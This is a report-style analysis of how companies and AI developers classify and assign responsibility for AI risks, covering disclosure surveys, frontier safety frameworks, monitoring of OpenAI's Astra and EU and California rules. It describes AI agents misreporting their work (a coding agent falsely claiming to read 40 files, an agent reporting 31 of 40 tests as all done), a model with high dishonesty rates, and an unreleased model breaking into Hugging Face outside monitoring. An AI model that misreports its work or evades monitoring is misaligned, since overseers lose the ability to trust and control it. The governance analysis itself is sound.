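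But Troester-Falk wants privacy staff to hand off some of the work. Data scientists should test for bias, security staff should deal with attacks on models, and engineers should design the controls on AI agents. Privacy staff often take on this work because nobody else has claimed it and senior leaders expect them to have an answer. In many companies, the department that should take over is overloaded or doesn't exist.

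AI can change even familiar compliance work. If a customer asks a company to delete personal data, privacy staff know how to find which databases and suppliers hold it. But if a supplier has already trained a model on the data, deleting the original record may not remove its influence on the model. Privacy staff can adapt by learning to ask about this. They would have less reason to look into the insurer's coding agent, because an agent can misreport its work without handling any personal data.

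### Councils and board committees

Many companies have also created groups to coordinate AI work across departments. *From Principles to Practice*, by the American business research organization The Conference Board, draws on a survey of 130 executives in governance, sustainability and corporate citizenship. According to the summary in Morrison's *AI Governance* (2026), 52% reported a central AI council or something similar, 36% relied on looser coordination, and 12% had no formal coordination.

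Other estimates vary widely. Fortune (2025) describes a survey of Fortune 500 executives by Sedgwick, which manages insurance claims. ISS and Glass Lewis, which advise shareholders on how to vote, instead examined what companies disclose (ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap*, 2026; Glass Lewis's study, summarized by the Society for Corporate Governance, 2026). The accounting firm EY did a similar study, which appears in Corporate Compliance Insights' *Board Oversight of AI Triples Since ’24*.

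| Source | Sample | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedgwick, in Fortune | Fortune 500 executives | Reported December 2025 | Survey | 70% said their company had an AI risk committee; 41% had a dedicated AI governance team |
| Glass Lewis, in Society for Corporate Governance | S&P 100 companies | Reported April 2026 | Review of proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before votes | 54% disclosed board oversight of AI |
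| EY, in Corporate Compliance Insights | 80 Fortune 100 companies | 2025 | Review of filings | 48% cited AI risk as part of board oversight, up from 16% a year earlier |
| ISS | 3,048 US companies | March 2026 | Review of public disclosures | 8% disclosed board oversight of AI |

Company size probably explains much of the range, since ISS included many smaller companies. Executives may also count an informal working group as a committee, while a company with a formal committee may not mention it to shareholders. Many of the committees are probably still working out what to do, since only 14% of executives in the Sedgwick survey considered their companies fully ready to deploy AI.

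If 41% of the largest US companies really have a dedicated AI team, companies fold AI risk into existing categories less often than the earlier theories suggest. But a team is only part of a standalone category, and the survey results don't show whether these teams have their own measures or pass most problems on to legal and security.

Morrison and Glass Lewis both found that companies usually assign board oversight of AI to an existing committee. Morrison reports that the most common choice is the audit committee, which mainly oversees a company's accounts and often its risks, but that companies have been shifting towards technology committees since 2023.

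Companies may assign AI to the audit committee because it already receives reports about risk, much as Ocasio's attention theory would predict. Its members' knowledge of AI doesn't seem to be the reason. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* found that 46% of outside directors with AI skills sat on audit committees, compared with 42% on compensation committees and 39% on nominating committees. Directors with security skills were more concentrated on audit committees.

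A company's choice of board committee for a risk is weak evidence of how it categorizes that risk below the board. EY found that 81% of Fortune 100 companies had given cybersecurity to the audit committee, up from 61% in 2018. That committee also oversees financial reporting, but cyber risk had its own executives, rules and specialists throughout that period.

### What companies tell investors

Public companies in the US describe their most significant risks each year in a filing called Form 10-K. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* reports that the share of S&P 500 companies describing AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in filings available by August 15, 2025. *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (Vien, 2025) gives the 2024 share as 58%. The Conference Board's April 2026 update, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure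 of AI Risks Surges*, reports 83% as of December 2025.

In the August count, 38% of companies described AI as a reputational risk and 20% as a cybersecurity risk. The Conference Board also counted more specific concerns, and a company could have several:

- **Reputation:** 45 companies worried about AI projects that failed or disappointed, 42 about mistakes in products that customers use, and 24 about privacy.
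- **Cybersecurity:** 40 companies expected AI to make attacks worse, 18 mentioned weaknesses at suppliers, and 17 mentioned data breaches.
- **Law:** 41 companies cited changing regulations, and 12 cited the cost of complying with AI rules or the chance of enforcement.

"Reputational" describes the harm to the company but not the problem that causes it. A chatbot that insults customers and an expensive project that never works could both be listed as reputational risks, but they need different specialists. None of the published groups covers AI systems that misreport their own work. The closest may be a group of six companies with miscellaneous legal concerns, including who would be liable if an autonomous AI system caused harm.

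Executives ranked AI risks differently when the Conference Board asked which mattered most to their companies. Cybersecurity and data breaches came first with 58%, followed by privacy with 33%, operational problems with 28% and legal liability with 27%. The difference may mean that companies emphasize reputation when they write for investors and security when they discuss AI internally. But the survey covered only 130 people, and the two studies may have used different lists of risks.

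Researchers also disagree about how far to trust these filings. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of risk disclosures "inherently defensive". Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, think the disclosures are generally high quality because companies can face lawsuits or criminal charges for leaving things out. Both could be right, since a lawyer protecting the company has good reason to list anything that might cost investors money.

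### Few companies give AI its own risk factor

A risk factor is one entry in a 10-K's list of risks. Deloitte and the University of Southern California examined 434 S&P 500 companies' filings from November 2023 to April 2024. Ho reports in *Majority of Large Companies Say They Have Material AI Risks, Report Says* that 273 of the companies, or 63%, mentioned AI in at least one risk factor, but only a little over 15% had a risk factor devoted to AI.

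Most companies that mentioned AI therefore added it to entries about other risks. Even entries dedicated to AI often combined financial, cyber, reputational and legal risks, so such an entry could simply group the old categories under a new title.

Some of these AI risks were about using too little AI. More than 30% of companies said that failing to adopt AI could harm their business, and a similar share feared losing customers to competitors that used it. A count of companies that disclose AI risk therefore includes some that mainly worry about falling behind.

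The 15% figure is old, and the current share is probably higher because many more companies now mention AI. The next edition of the study, *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility* (Kingsley and Jaconi, 2026), doesn't update the figure. It examined 427 companies and found an average of 32 risk factors under five headings. The most common headings included legal, operational, financial and cybersecurity, but not AI.

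Kingsley and Jaconi recommend that companies take these headings from their internal risk registers, which suggests that many don't. A 10-K may therefore not show how a company classifies AI internally.

### What 200 companies acknowledge

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study, covers more than US filings. Its sample is the world's 100 most valuable listed companies on December 15, 2025, plus another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. The researchers collected 539 public documents, including every company's annual report, along with AI principles, policies and sustainability reports. They found most of these through searches in January and February 2026.

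A language model sorted passages from these documents into 24 kinds of AI risk, and people reviewed the results for each company. The researchers counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it recognized that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. In June they emailed companies to invite corrections. The emails reached 173 companies, and 16 replied.

Among the largest 100 companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none (95% confidence interval: 54% to 70%). These figures are not directly comparable with the Conference Board's finding that 83% of S&P 500 companies disclose AI risk, because the studies cover different companies and count different things. For example, the fear of adopting AI too slowly is not one of the 24 risks.

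The researchers then compared the acknowledgements with ratings from 272 AI risk experts, who had estimated the chance that each risk would cause severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 if organizations took no additional precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The table shows ten of the risks.

| Risk | Experts' estimated chance of severe or catastrophic harm | Largest 100 companies that acknowledged it | General-purpose AI developers among them that acknowledged it |
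|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 53.9% | 4% | 4 of 13 |
| Competitive dynamics (racing at the expense of safety) | 53.4% | 0% | 0 of 13 |
| False information | 51.9% | 16% | 6 of 13 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 50.0% | 35% | 8 of 13 |
| Power centralization | 49.6% | 0% | 0 of 13 |
| Loss of privacy | 44.0% | 26% | 9 of 13 |
| Discrimination | 39.4% | 41% | 11 of 13 |
| Misalignment | 39.3% | 2% | 2 of 13 |
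| Devaluation of human creativity | 37.3% | 25% | 9 of 13 |
| Fraud and scams | 35.8% | 29% | 6 of 13 |

Across the risks they compared, Saeri and colleagues found no clear relationship between the experts' estimates and how often companies acknowledged a risk. The estimates are opinions about events that mostly haven't happened, and people who specialize in AI risk may overestimate it. But the experts gave discrimination and misalignment almost the same chance of severe harm, while 41 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment.

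Existing departments could explain much of that gap. Companies had discrimination laws to follow, and complaint procedures and trained staff to handle discrimination, long before they used AI. Most have nothing similar for misalignment. Discrimination by AI has also been in the news for years and is easier to explain to a customer than misalignment. The study can't separate these explanations.

The high figure for discrimination also counts against the prediction that companies mainly describe harm to themselves. In its code of ethics, for example, the cosmetics company L'Oréal describes an AI tool for identifying skin concerns, which worked less well on some skin tones. L'Oréal tells employees there not to launch a tool that doesn't serve all consumers. The chipmaker NVIDIA mentions bias in its annual report alongside defects and errors in AI products, which is closer to treating bias as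 a quality problem.

"Devaluation of human creativity" is an example of a broad risk becoming a narrow one. It is the risk that AI will disrupt creative work and make people value human skill less. Saeri and colleagues publish five examples of companies acknowledging it. Four of them, from Disney, L'Oréal, Apple and Qualcomm, are about copyright and other intellectual property. The fifth, from the Japanese trading company Itochu, is about the livelihoods of voice actors.

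Companies were about 7 percentage points more likely to acknowledge a risk for each additional point on a five-point scale of how vulnerable experts considered their industry to it. But they were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that experts held them most responsible for addressing. For companies that deploy AI, experts gave the highest responsibility rating to problems arising from interactions between several AI systems, but only 1% of the large deployers acknowledged this risk.

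### Two developers out of thirteen

Saeri and colleagues emphasize that 85% of general-purpose AI developers (11 of 13) acknowledged discrimination and only 15% (two of 13) acknowledged misalignment. If the researchers missed statements about misalignment by two other developers, the true misalignment figure would be twice as high, but still far below the figure for discrimination.

The 13 companies are Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, NVIDIA, IBM, Salesforce, Samsung, AMD, Alibaba, Tencent and China Mobile. Saeri and colleagues consider general-purpose AI development the main role of only three of them, Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. A phone network or a chipmaker would probably write less about misalignment than a company whose main AI work is building advanced models.

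Only Alphabet and IBM acknowledged misalignment. The 2024 version of Google's safety framework briefly noted that it might need additions to protect against models that act against people. IBM gave a longer list for AI agents, including deceptive tactics and applying learned goals in situations where they don't fit. Its list also included people using agents for unintended purposes, which many researchers would call misuse.

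The researchers excluded model cards, the documents that developers publish about individual models, because they wanted to study company-wide governance. This is reasonable, but developers may discuss misalignment mainly in model cards. The low figure is therefore better evidence of what developers include in company-wide documents than of what their own researchers know.

The passages are also hard to classify. When two people sorted the same passages, the risks they chose overlapped by only about half to two-thirds on average. Companies may describe misaligned behavior without using the word "misalignment". If the insurer in the earlier example warned that AI agents sometimes give inaccurate reports of their work, a reviewer could reasonably file the warning under "false information" or "capability and robustness". Eighteen of the largest 100 companies acknowledged the second category,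 which covers AI that fails to perform reliably, and some of them may have noticed misaligned behavior.

### Weapons or ordinary cybercrime?

Of the five risks that experts considered most severe, companies often acknowledged only "weapons and cyberattacks". This category covers both a criminal who uses AI to write better malware and a terrorist who uses it to develop a biological weapon. A company worried about malware needs good security, while a developer worried about biological weapons has to stop its own model from helping to make them.

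In the published examples, PepsiCo and T-Mobile warned that attackers could use AI against them, while Google and Microsoft said their own models could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack.

Saeri and colleagues don't report how many companies meant each one, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Of the 35 large companies that acknowledged the risk, eight were general-purpose AI developers. The other 27 included nine financial companies, such as banks and insurers. Even if all eight developers meant misuse of their own models, more than three-quarters of the acknowledgements came from companies that have no general-purpose model to misuse.

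Most of the 27 were probably describing cybercrime that their security departments already deal with, made worse by AI, though a few might have meant something else, such as autonomous weapons. The 35% is therefore weak evidence of how many companies have considered frontier risk. Folding may also have worked well here, since a CISO is the right person to protect PepsiCo from malware, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

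### What silence can mean

A company that doesn't mention a risk in public may still manage it. It may consider the risk too small to matter to investors, or worry that a detailed description would help competitors, attackers or people who want to sue. The researchers could also have missed a document, or the company could have published one after the search ended.

In the study, 71 of the largest 100 companies described at least one precaution against AI risks, but only 68 acknowledged any of the 24 risks. So at least three companies described precautions without acknowledging any of the risks. Most companies also didn't explain which risk a precaution was for.

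A company's acknowledgment of a risk is little evidence of how well it manages that risk, since the statement may be only symbolic compliance. Saeri and colleagues suggest that researchers also interview companies and collect incident reports.

They also want companies to report on a short list of common risks, plus any especially relevant to their industry or role in AI, and to say which risk each precaution addresses. This would make it easier to tell whether a company has thought about a risk. Currently, a company can complete the voluntary reporting form of the Hiroshima AI Process, an international transparency effort, without naming any AI risk it faces.

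A standard list would have the same weakness as the short fault trees, because companies might stop looking for risks that aren't on it. But the present system, in which companies choose which risks to acknowledge, does little to encourage a wider search. More than half of the acknowledgements from the largest 100 companies concerned five of the 24 risks.

The study also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, some of the most important AI developers, because Saeri and colleagues selected companies by stock market value and these three were not publicly listed. The finding that two of 13 developers acknowledged misalignment therefore doesn't apply to these three. Unlisted developers don't have to file a 10-K, but several publish safety frameworks about the severe risks that most listed companies leave out.

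## Which risks AI developers' safety frameworks name

The severe risks listed in AI developers' frontier safety frameworks look similar, but developers disagree about whether to set thresholds for manipulation, and they rarely list misalignment as a separate risk.

### Five developers' lists

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories, the capabilities the company measures most closely before a release. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability would make an existing route to severe harm much easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open a new route to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company complies with new laws and has a different list of risks.

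Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets critical capability levels, while Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from specific catastrophic outcomes. In December 2025, xAI (2025) used two broad categories, malicious use and loss of control, with numerical thresholds. Six months later, xAI (2026) replaced them with the risk list from the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies heavily on risk reports. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

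| Framework | Risks it names | What triggers action | Closest entry to misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High or Critical capability | "Research categories" such as undermining safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | CBRN; cyber offense; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Three tiers for every risk except manipulation | Loss of control |
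| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research and misalignment | Critical capability levels, plus a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness | Shares a chapter with AI that speeds up AI research |
| Meta, version 2 | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control | Specific catastrophic outcomes | Loss of control |
| xAI, June 2026 | CBRN; offensive cybersecurity; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Numerical thresholds in the December 2025 version | Loss of control |
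| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | No chapters on individual risks | Risk reports, with rules for external review | No separate chapter |

Anthropic's original policy worked more like the others. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the policy matched levels of capability with required precautions, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a rewrite that it said would make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). A risk report can discuss a danger that no threshold covers, but its value depends heavily on who writes and reviews it.

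More frameworks now name loss of control as a risk. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI* presents it as a new section of the company's framework, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) gives it a separate threshold from "advanced autonomy". These entries count against the prediction that companies describe a new risk mainly as harm to themselves. So does OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which refers to deaths, grave injuries and economic damage on a huge scale, since most of the victims would be outside the company.

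### Where misalignment fits

Most of the thresholds describe a model's capabilities, while misalignment concerns how it tends to behave. The coding agent in the insurance example claimed that it had read 40 files, which required no dangerous capability. In OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, a model reaches the second tier if it is about as capable as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, but the insurer could have caught its agent by checking the activity log.

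The Preparedness Framework deals with misalignment partly through its cybersecurity category. If a model has High cyber capability, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment before using it widely inside the company. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only tracked category that triggers this requirement. The framework also lists a report on misalignment safeguards for models with High capability in any category, but only as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, a capability OpenAI is still researching.

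Connecting misalignment with hacking ability makes sense because a model that can hack well and act alone for a long time might disable the monitoring that OpenAI uses to detect every other risk. But a model can be badly misaligned without being a good hacker, and such a model would trigger fewer precautions.

Google DeepMind connects misalignment with a different capability, machine learning research. The April 2026 update to its framework merged the two, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This also makes sense, since a misaligned model could do a lot of damage if its developer relied on it to build the next one. But it could lead staff to worry about misalignment mainly in models that are good at research.

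OpenAI tests for ordinary misaligned behavior. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long chapter on alignment, separate from the chapter on preparedness. It covers deception in coding tasks, obeying restrictions and behavior in realistic workplaces, and includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Misalignment therefore doesn't fit the prediction that nobody is responsible for a risk with no category, because people at OpenAI measure it. But the Preparedness Framework sets no level of deception that would by itself require the company to delay a release.

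xAI once had something close to such a limit. Its August 2025 framework used a dishonesty rate of 50% as a threshold for loss of control, according to the critical essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. A week later, xAI announced a coding model with a rate of 71.9%. The company explained that the model was for agentic coding and that it did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result was not a serious concern. An insurer that relies on a coding agent's reports would probably disagree. A threshold for misaligned behavior is possible, but it achieves little if the developer can explain away a result that exceeds it.

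### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion among its tracked categories. The company rated the risk in each category before and after adding safeguards, and could release a model only if every rating after safeguards was "medium" or lower. A higher rating for persuasion alone could therefore, in principle, block a release.

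On April 15, 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* announced that the company would now handle persuasion outside the framework, through its Model Spec (a document describing how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

OpenAI gave two main reasons for not tracking persuasion: it did not meet the company's new criteria for tracked categories, and many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI's examples of such solutions were its work on an industry standard for showing where digital content comes from and its support for state laws on the same subject.

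A tracked risk now has to meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** people could not already cause the same harm, on the same scale or at the same cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
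- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm immediately, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

OpenAI did not publish an assessment of persuasion against each criterion, but severity was probably the main obstacle. A foreign government could use a model to swing a national election without directly killing anyone or destroying anything. The last criterion is also hard to meet because propaganda usually works slowly and others can answer it, although a country can't easily repeat an election.

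One objection is that the definition measures severity in deaths and financial losses, so it excludes damage to an election from the start, however large that damage is. Another is that usage policies take effect mostly after release and rely on investigators finding people who are trying to hide, whereas testing a model before release doesn't require catching anyone.

OpenAI's position is still defensible. A laboratory test can't show whether a campaign would reach voters or change an election result, while investigators can study real campaigns. Withholding a persuasive model would also keep it from doctors and teachers, who can put its ability to persuade to good use.

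When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, it said it would continue to study how persuasive its models were and to investigate misuse. However, the framework no longer requires a persuasion rating before release or sets a threshold for one. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews tracked categories, makes recommendations to OpenAI's leaders, who make the final decision. The leaders can presumably still hold back a manipulative model, but without a persuasion rating, the committee isn't required to raise the subject.

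In the same revision, OpenAI also made nuclear and radiological threats a research category, partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons without access to classified information. It did not claim that nuclear weapons were a minor danger. This supports the prediction that organizations narrow their descriptions of a risk to what they can measure, though the framework still lists the risks in its research categories.

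### Google DeepMind makes the opposite choice

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. A representative told reporters that the company had developed new tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

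Google DeepMind (2026) describes tests of how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries. Researchers record participants' attitudes on a subject, then randomly assign each person to a comparison group without AI or to a conversation with a model, with or without explicit instructions for the model to steer them. Afterwards, the researchers measure attitudes again, observe what participants choose to do, and explain the experiment to them.

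These experiments are some evidence that manipulation can be measured before release. But they measure changes in individual people shortly after a conversation, not the effect of a campaign on a country. Google DeepMind calls the capability level exploratory. The analysis of version 3.1 also finds that the framework relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders, so it is uncertain how much this threshold would restrict a release.

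OpenAI again listed manipulation as a risk in May 2026, as one of four systemic risks in its Frontier Governance Framework. The framework defines manipulation broadly enough to include election interference. But OpenAI gave it no tiers, did not restore the earlier threshold, and wrote that it was still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. The company still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

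When it published the new document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still assesses the three tracked categories the company chose in April 2025, which do not include persuasion.

### What a tracked category can trigger

Events in the summer of 2026 show how much difference a tracked category can make. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Separately, OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

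According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Whenever Astra used tools, an automated system had to monitor it. Staff were expected to stop the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

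OpenAI was responding to both events, so the threshold can't explain all of these measures, but it clearly mattered for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model had reached the Critical level, which required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI published the system card two days later. If Astra had instead become exceptionally good at manipulating voters, it would have crossed no threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

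The Hugging Face incident also shows that a developer can name a risk and still fail to monitor for it. OpenAI had tracked cybersecurity as a risk category since 2023, yet it was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous and did not cover every test or training run in which a model used tools.

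### Lists set by law

Developers no longer choose all of these categories themselves. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies four systemic risks: CBRN, cyber offense, loss of control and harmful manipulation. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from the AI evaluator METR, shows how a developer could follow the code. The template's definition of systemic risk covers foreseeable large-scale harm, including damage to people's health, security and basic rights, or to society as a whole.

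California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act uses a narrower definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

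An event can meet one of these definitions and not another. Suppose a model carries out a cyberattack on its own and destroys $5 billion of property. That would be catastrophic under California's law, but the damage would be far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If someone used a model to manipulate an election and nobody was hurt, the event would probably meet neither of those definitions, but it could be a systemic risk under the European code. The insurer's false report would meet none of the three definitions.

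The law seems to have influenced which risks developers list. xAI wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with California's law and divided risks into malicious use and loss of control. The June 2026 version follows the European code and adds harmful manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, before the EU published its code that July. It later named manipulation again in a document written partly to satisfy the code. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and manipulation is not one of its three risk areas.

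Google DeepMind added manipulation two months after the code appeared, so the law may have influenced that decision too. But the company also developed experiments and a capability level, which suggests it took the subject seriously for its own reasons. OpenAI's entry looks more like symbolic compliance, although the company has publicly explained why it doesn't think tests before release are the best approach.

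Companies' early frameworks also influenced regulation. GovAI notes that they served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. This resembles the way employers influenced judges in Edelman's research. Companies' early choices about which risks to name may have had more influence than voluntary policies usually do, because some of those choices are now difficult to reverse.

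### Adding a risk that nobody has named

Fixed lists let developers spend years improving tests for known dangers and let outsiders compare the results. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons, for example, cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and designing them required experts. Nobody could prepare tests this detailed for every imaginable risk.

People tend to overlook whatever a list leaves out, as they did in the fault tree experiment. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that current frameworks concentrate on predefined categories and do not define processes for detecting emerging threats.

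OpenAI has at least a partial process for adding new risks to its framework. The 2023 version included a process for identifying unknown risks. Under the 2025 version, the company uses its own research and outside experts to look for capabilities that could cause severe harm. It can make such a capability a research category while it develops tests, then a tracked category. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results of periodic reviews. But OpenAI tracks only measurable risks, so the least understood dangers may remain research categories for a long time, and the framework sets no deadline for moving them.

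OpenAI's process for changing its Frontier Governance Framework gives existing departments more influence. Those who may propose updates include the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. The legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are needed to keep the document adequate. OpenAI must assess the document at least once a year, considering new laws, new capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry.

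This is reasonable for a document about legal obligations, but lawyers are likely to notice a new statute sooner than an odd pattern in a model's behavior. An engineer who found such a pattern would first have to persuade someone on the list to propose a change.

Incident reports may be better for discovering unnamed risks, because staff can record an event before categorizing it. OpenAI's AI safety incident plan accepts reports from employees, users, regulators, the press and automated monitoring, and uses broader definitions than the law requires. In principle, this could work like the airline's safety unit in Macrae's study, where investigators connected minor events that nobody had grouped before. That would depend on whether staff also examine incidents that caused no harm, and whether anyone compares them.

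OpenAI is also considering a different kind of framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risks, as in aviation or nuclear power. The proposed guidelines also cover investigations of misalignment incidents.

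Under a threshold system, a developer can proceed if its model stays below every listed limit. A safety case would require the developer to argue that the whole training run is acceptably safe, which makes it harder to ignore a danger just because it has no category. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. The people writing them would also start from the dangers they already know, so outside reviewers would need enough access to look for others.

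## Who is responsible for severe risks inside AI developers

A safety framework can require a developer to delay a dangerous model, but a person or committee still has to order the delay. The largest developers differ in how they divide this responsibility among executives, internal committees and board members.

### Officers, councils and board committees

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version of the policy, the officer had to approve important decisions to train or release a model and tell the board about serious violations. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, took on the job that month. The power to approve releases is valuable because it gives the officer authority over the people doing the risky work, which Equifax's security chief lacked. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members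 have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes decisions about severe risks after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024 and chose Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, to lead it. The committee can delay a release, but not if it learns of the problem too late, as BP's board committee did.

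Google DeepMind relies more on internal councils. The February 2025 version of its framework listed three councils that might approve the company's response when a model neared a critical capability level. It joined their names with "and/or", so an outsider could not tell which of them had to approve it.

These arrangements are a poor test of the prediction that companies assign a new risk to the department with the right tools, even if another department understands the risk better. At an AI developer, the researchers who can test a model for dangerous capabilities are often also the ones who understand them best. The prediction does fit OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the legal department controls.

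### What twelve frameworks promised

Lily Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, compared the published frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

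The median score for governance was 20%. The median for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% on this measure because it described a similar position in detail, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

A company that matched its best peer on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. The gap between that score and the median was larger for governance than for any other part of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries but may still have to invent methods for analyzing the risks. If so, most developers could have named a risk officer without waiting for new research.

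The study scored companies' documents rather than their practices. A company with an excellent internal auditor would score 0% if its framework didn't mention one, and a company could score well by describing an officer who has no influence. The benchmark also came partly from earlier work by one of the researchers, and a developer might reasonably object that a young industry doesn't need every structure found in a nuclear plant. The scores are therefore only weak evidence for the prediction that some risks have no owner, and better evidence that outsiders often can't find out who the owner is.

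The wording of the frameworks makes it harder to tell who is responsible. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and the frameworks often left unclear who had the final say or a veto.

The scores are now a year old. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and OpenAI has published a second framework that gives formal roles to its compliance chief and general counsel. Six large companies have also promised to hire outside auditors. New scores would probably show more independent checking, but none of these changes requires a developer to appoint an executive risk officer.

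### Four jobs under the European code

The EU's code of practice comes closer to requiring one. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Its safety chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs: ownership, support and monitoring, assurance, and oversight.

Suppose an AI agent at a developer reports running all 40 of the safety tests planned for a new model but has run only 31. The head of research would be responsible for fixing the problem. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, would check whether the research department was catching false reports like this one. Internal or outside auditors would examine whether those checks worked, and a board committee would oversee everyone.

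The one strict condition in the code's model arrangement is that the executive who monitors the risk must not also run the research or product work that creates it. A chief science officer would therefore be a natural owner of the risk but probably couldn't monitor it. The reason is the one Steve Katz gave for not wanting security chiefs to report to the head of IT.

If a company follows this arrangement, regulators presume that it has met the requirement to allocate responsibility. This saves time, but it resembles how US courts came to accept employers' grievance procedures as evidence of fair treatment. A company whose chief risk officer had only two assistants and no access to training logs would still match the arrangement on paper. The code tries to prevent this by separately requiring companies to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

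### What California makes developers report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act relies more on publication. Large frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe the internal governance that puts it into practice and cover models used only inside the company. Developers also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use.

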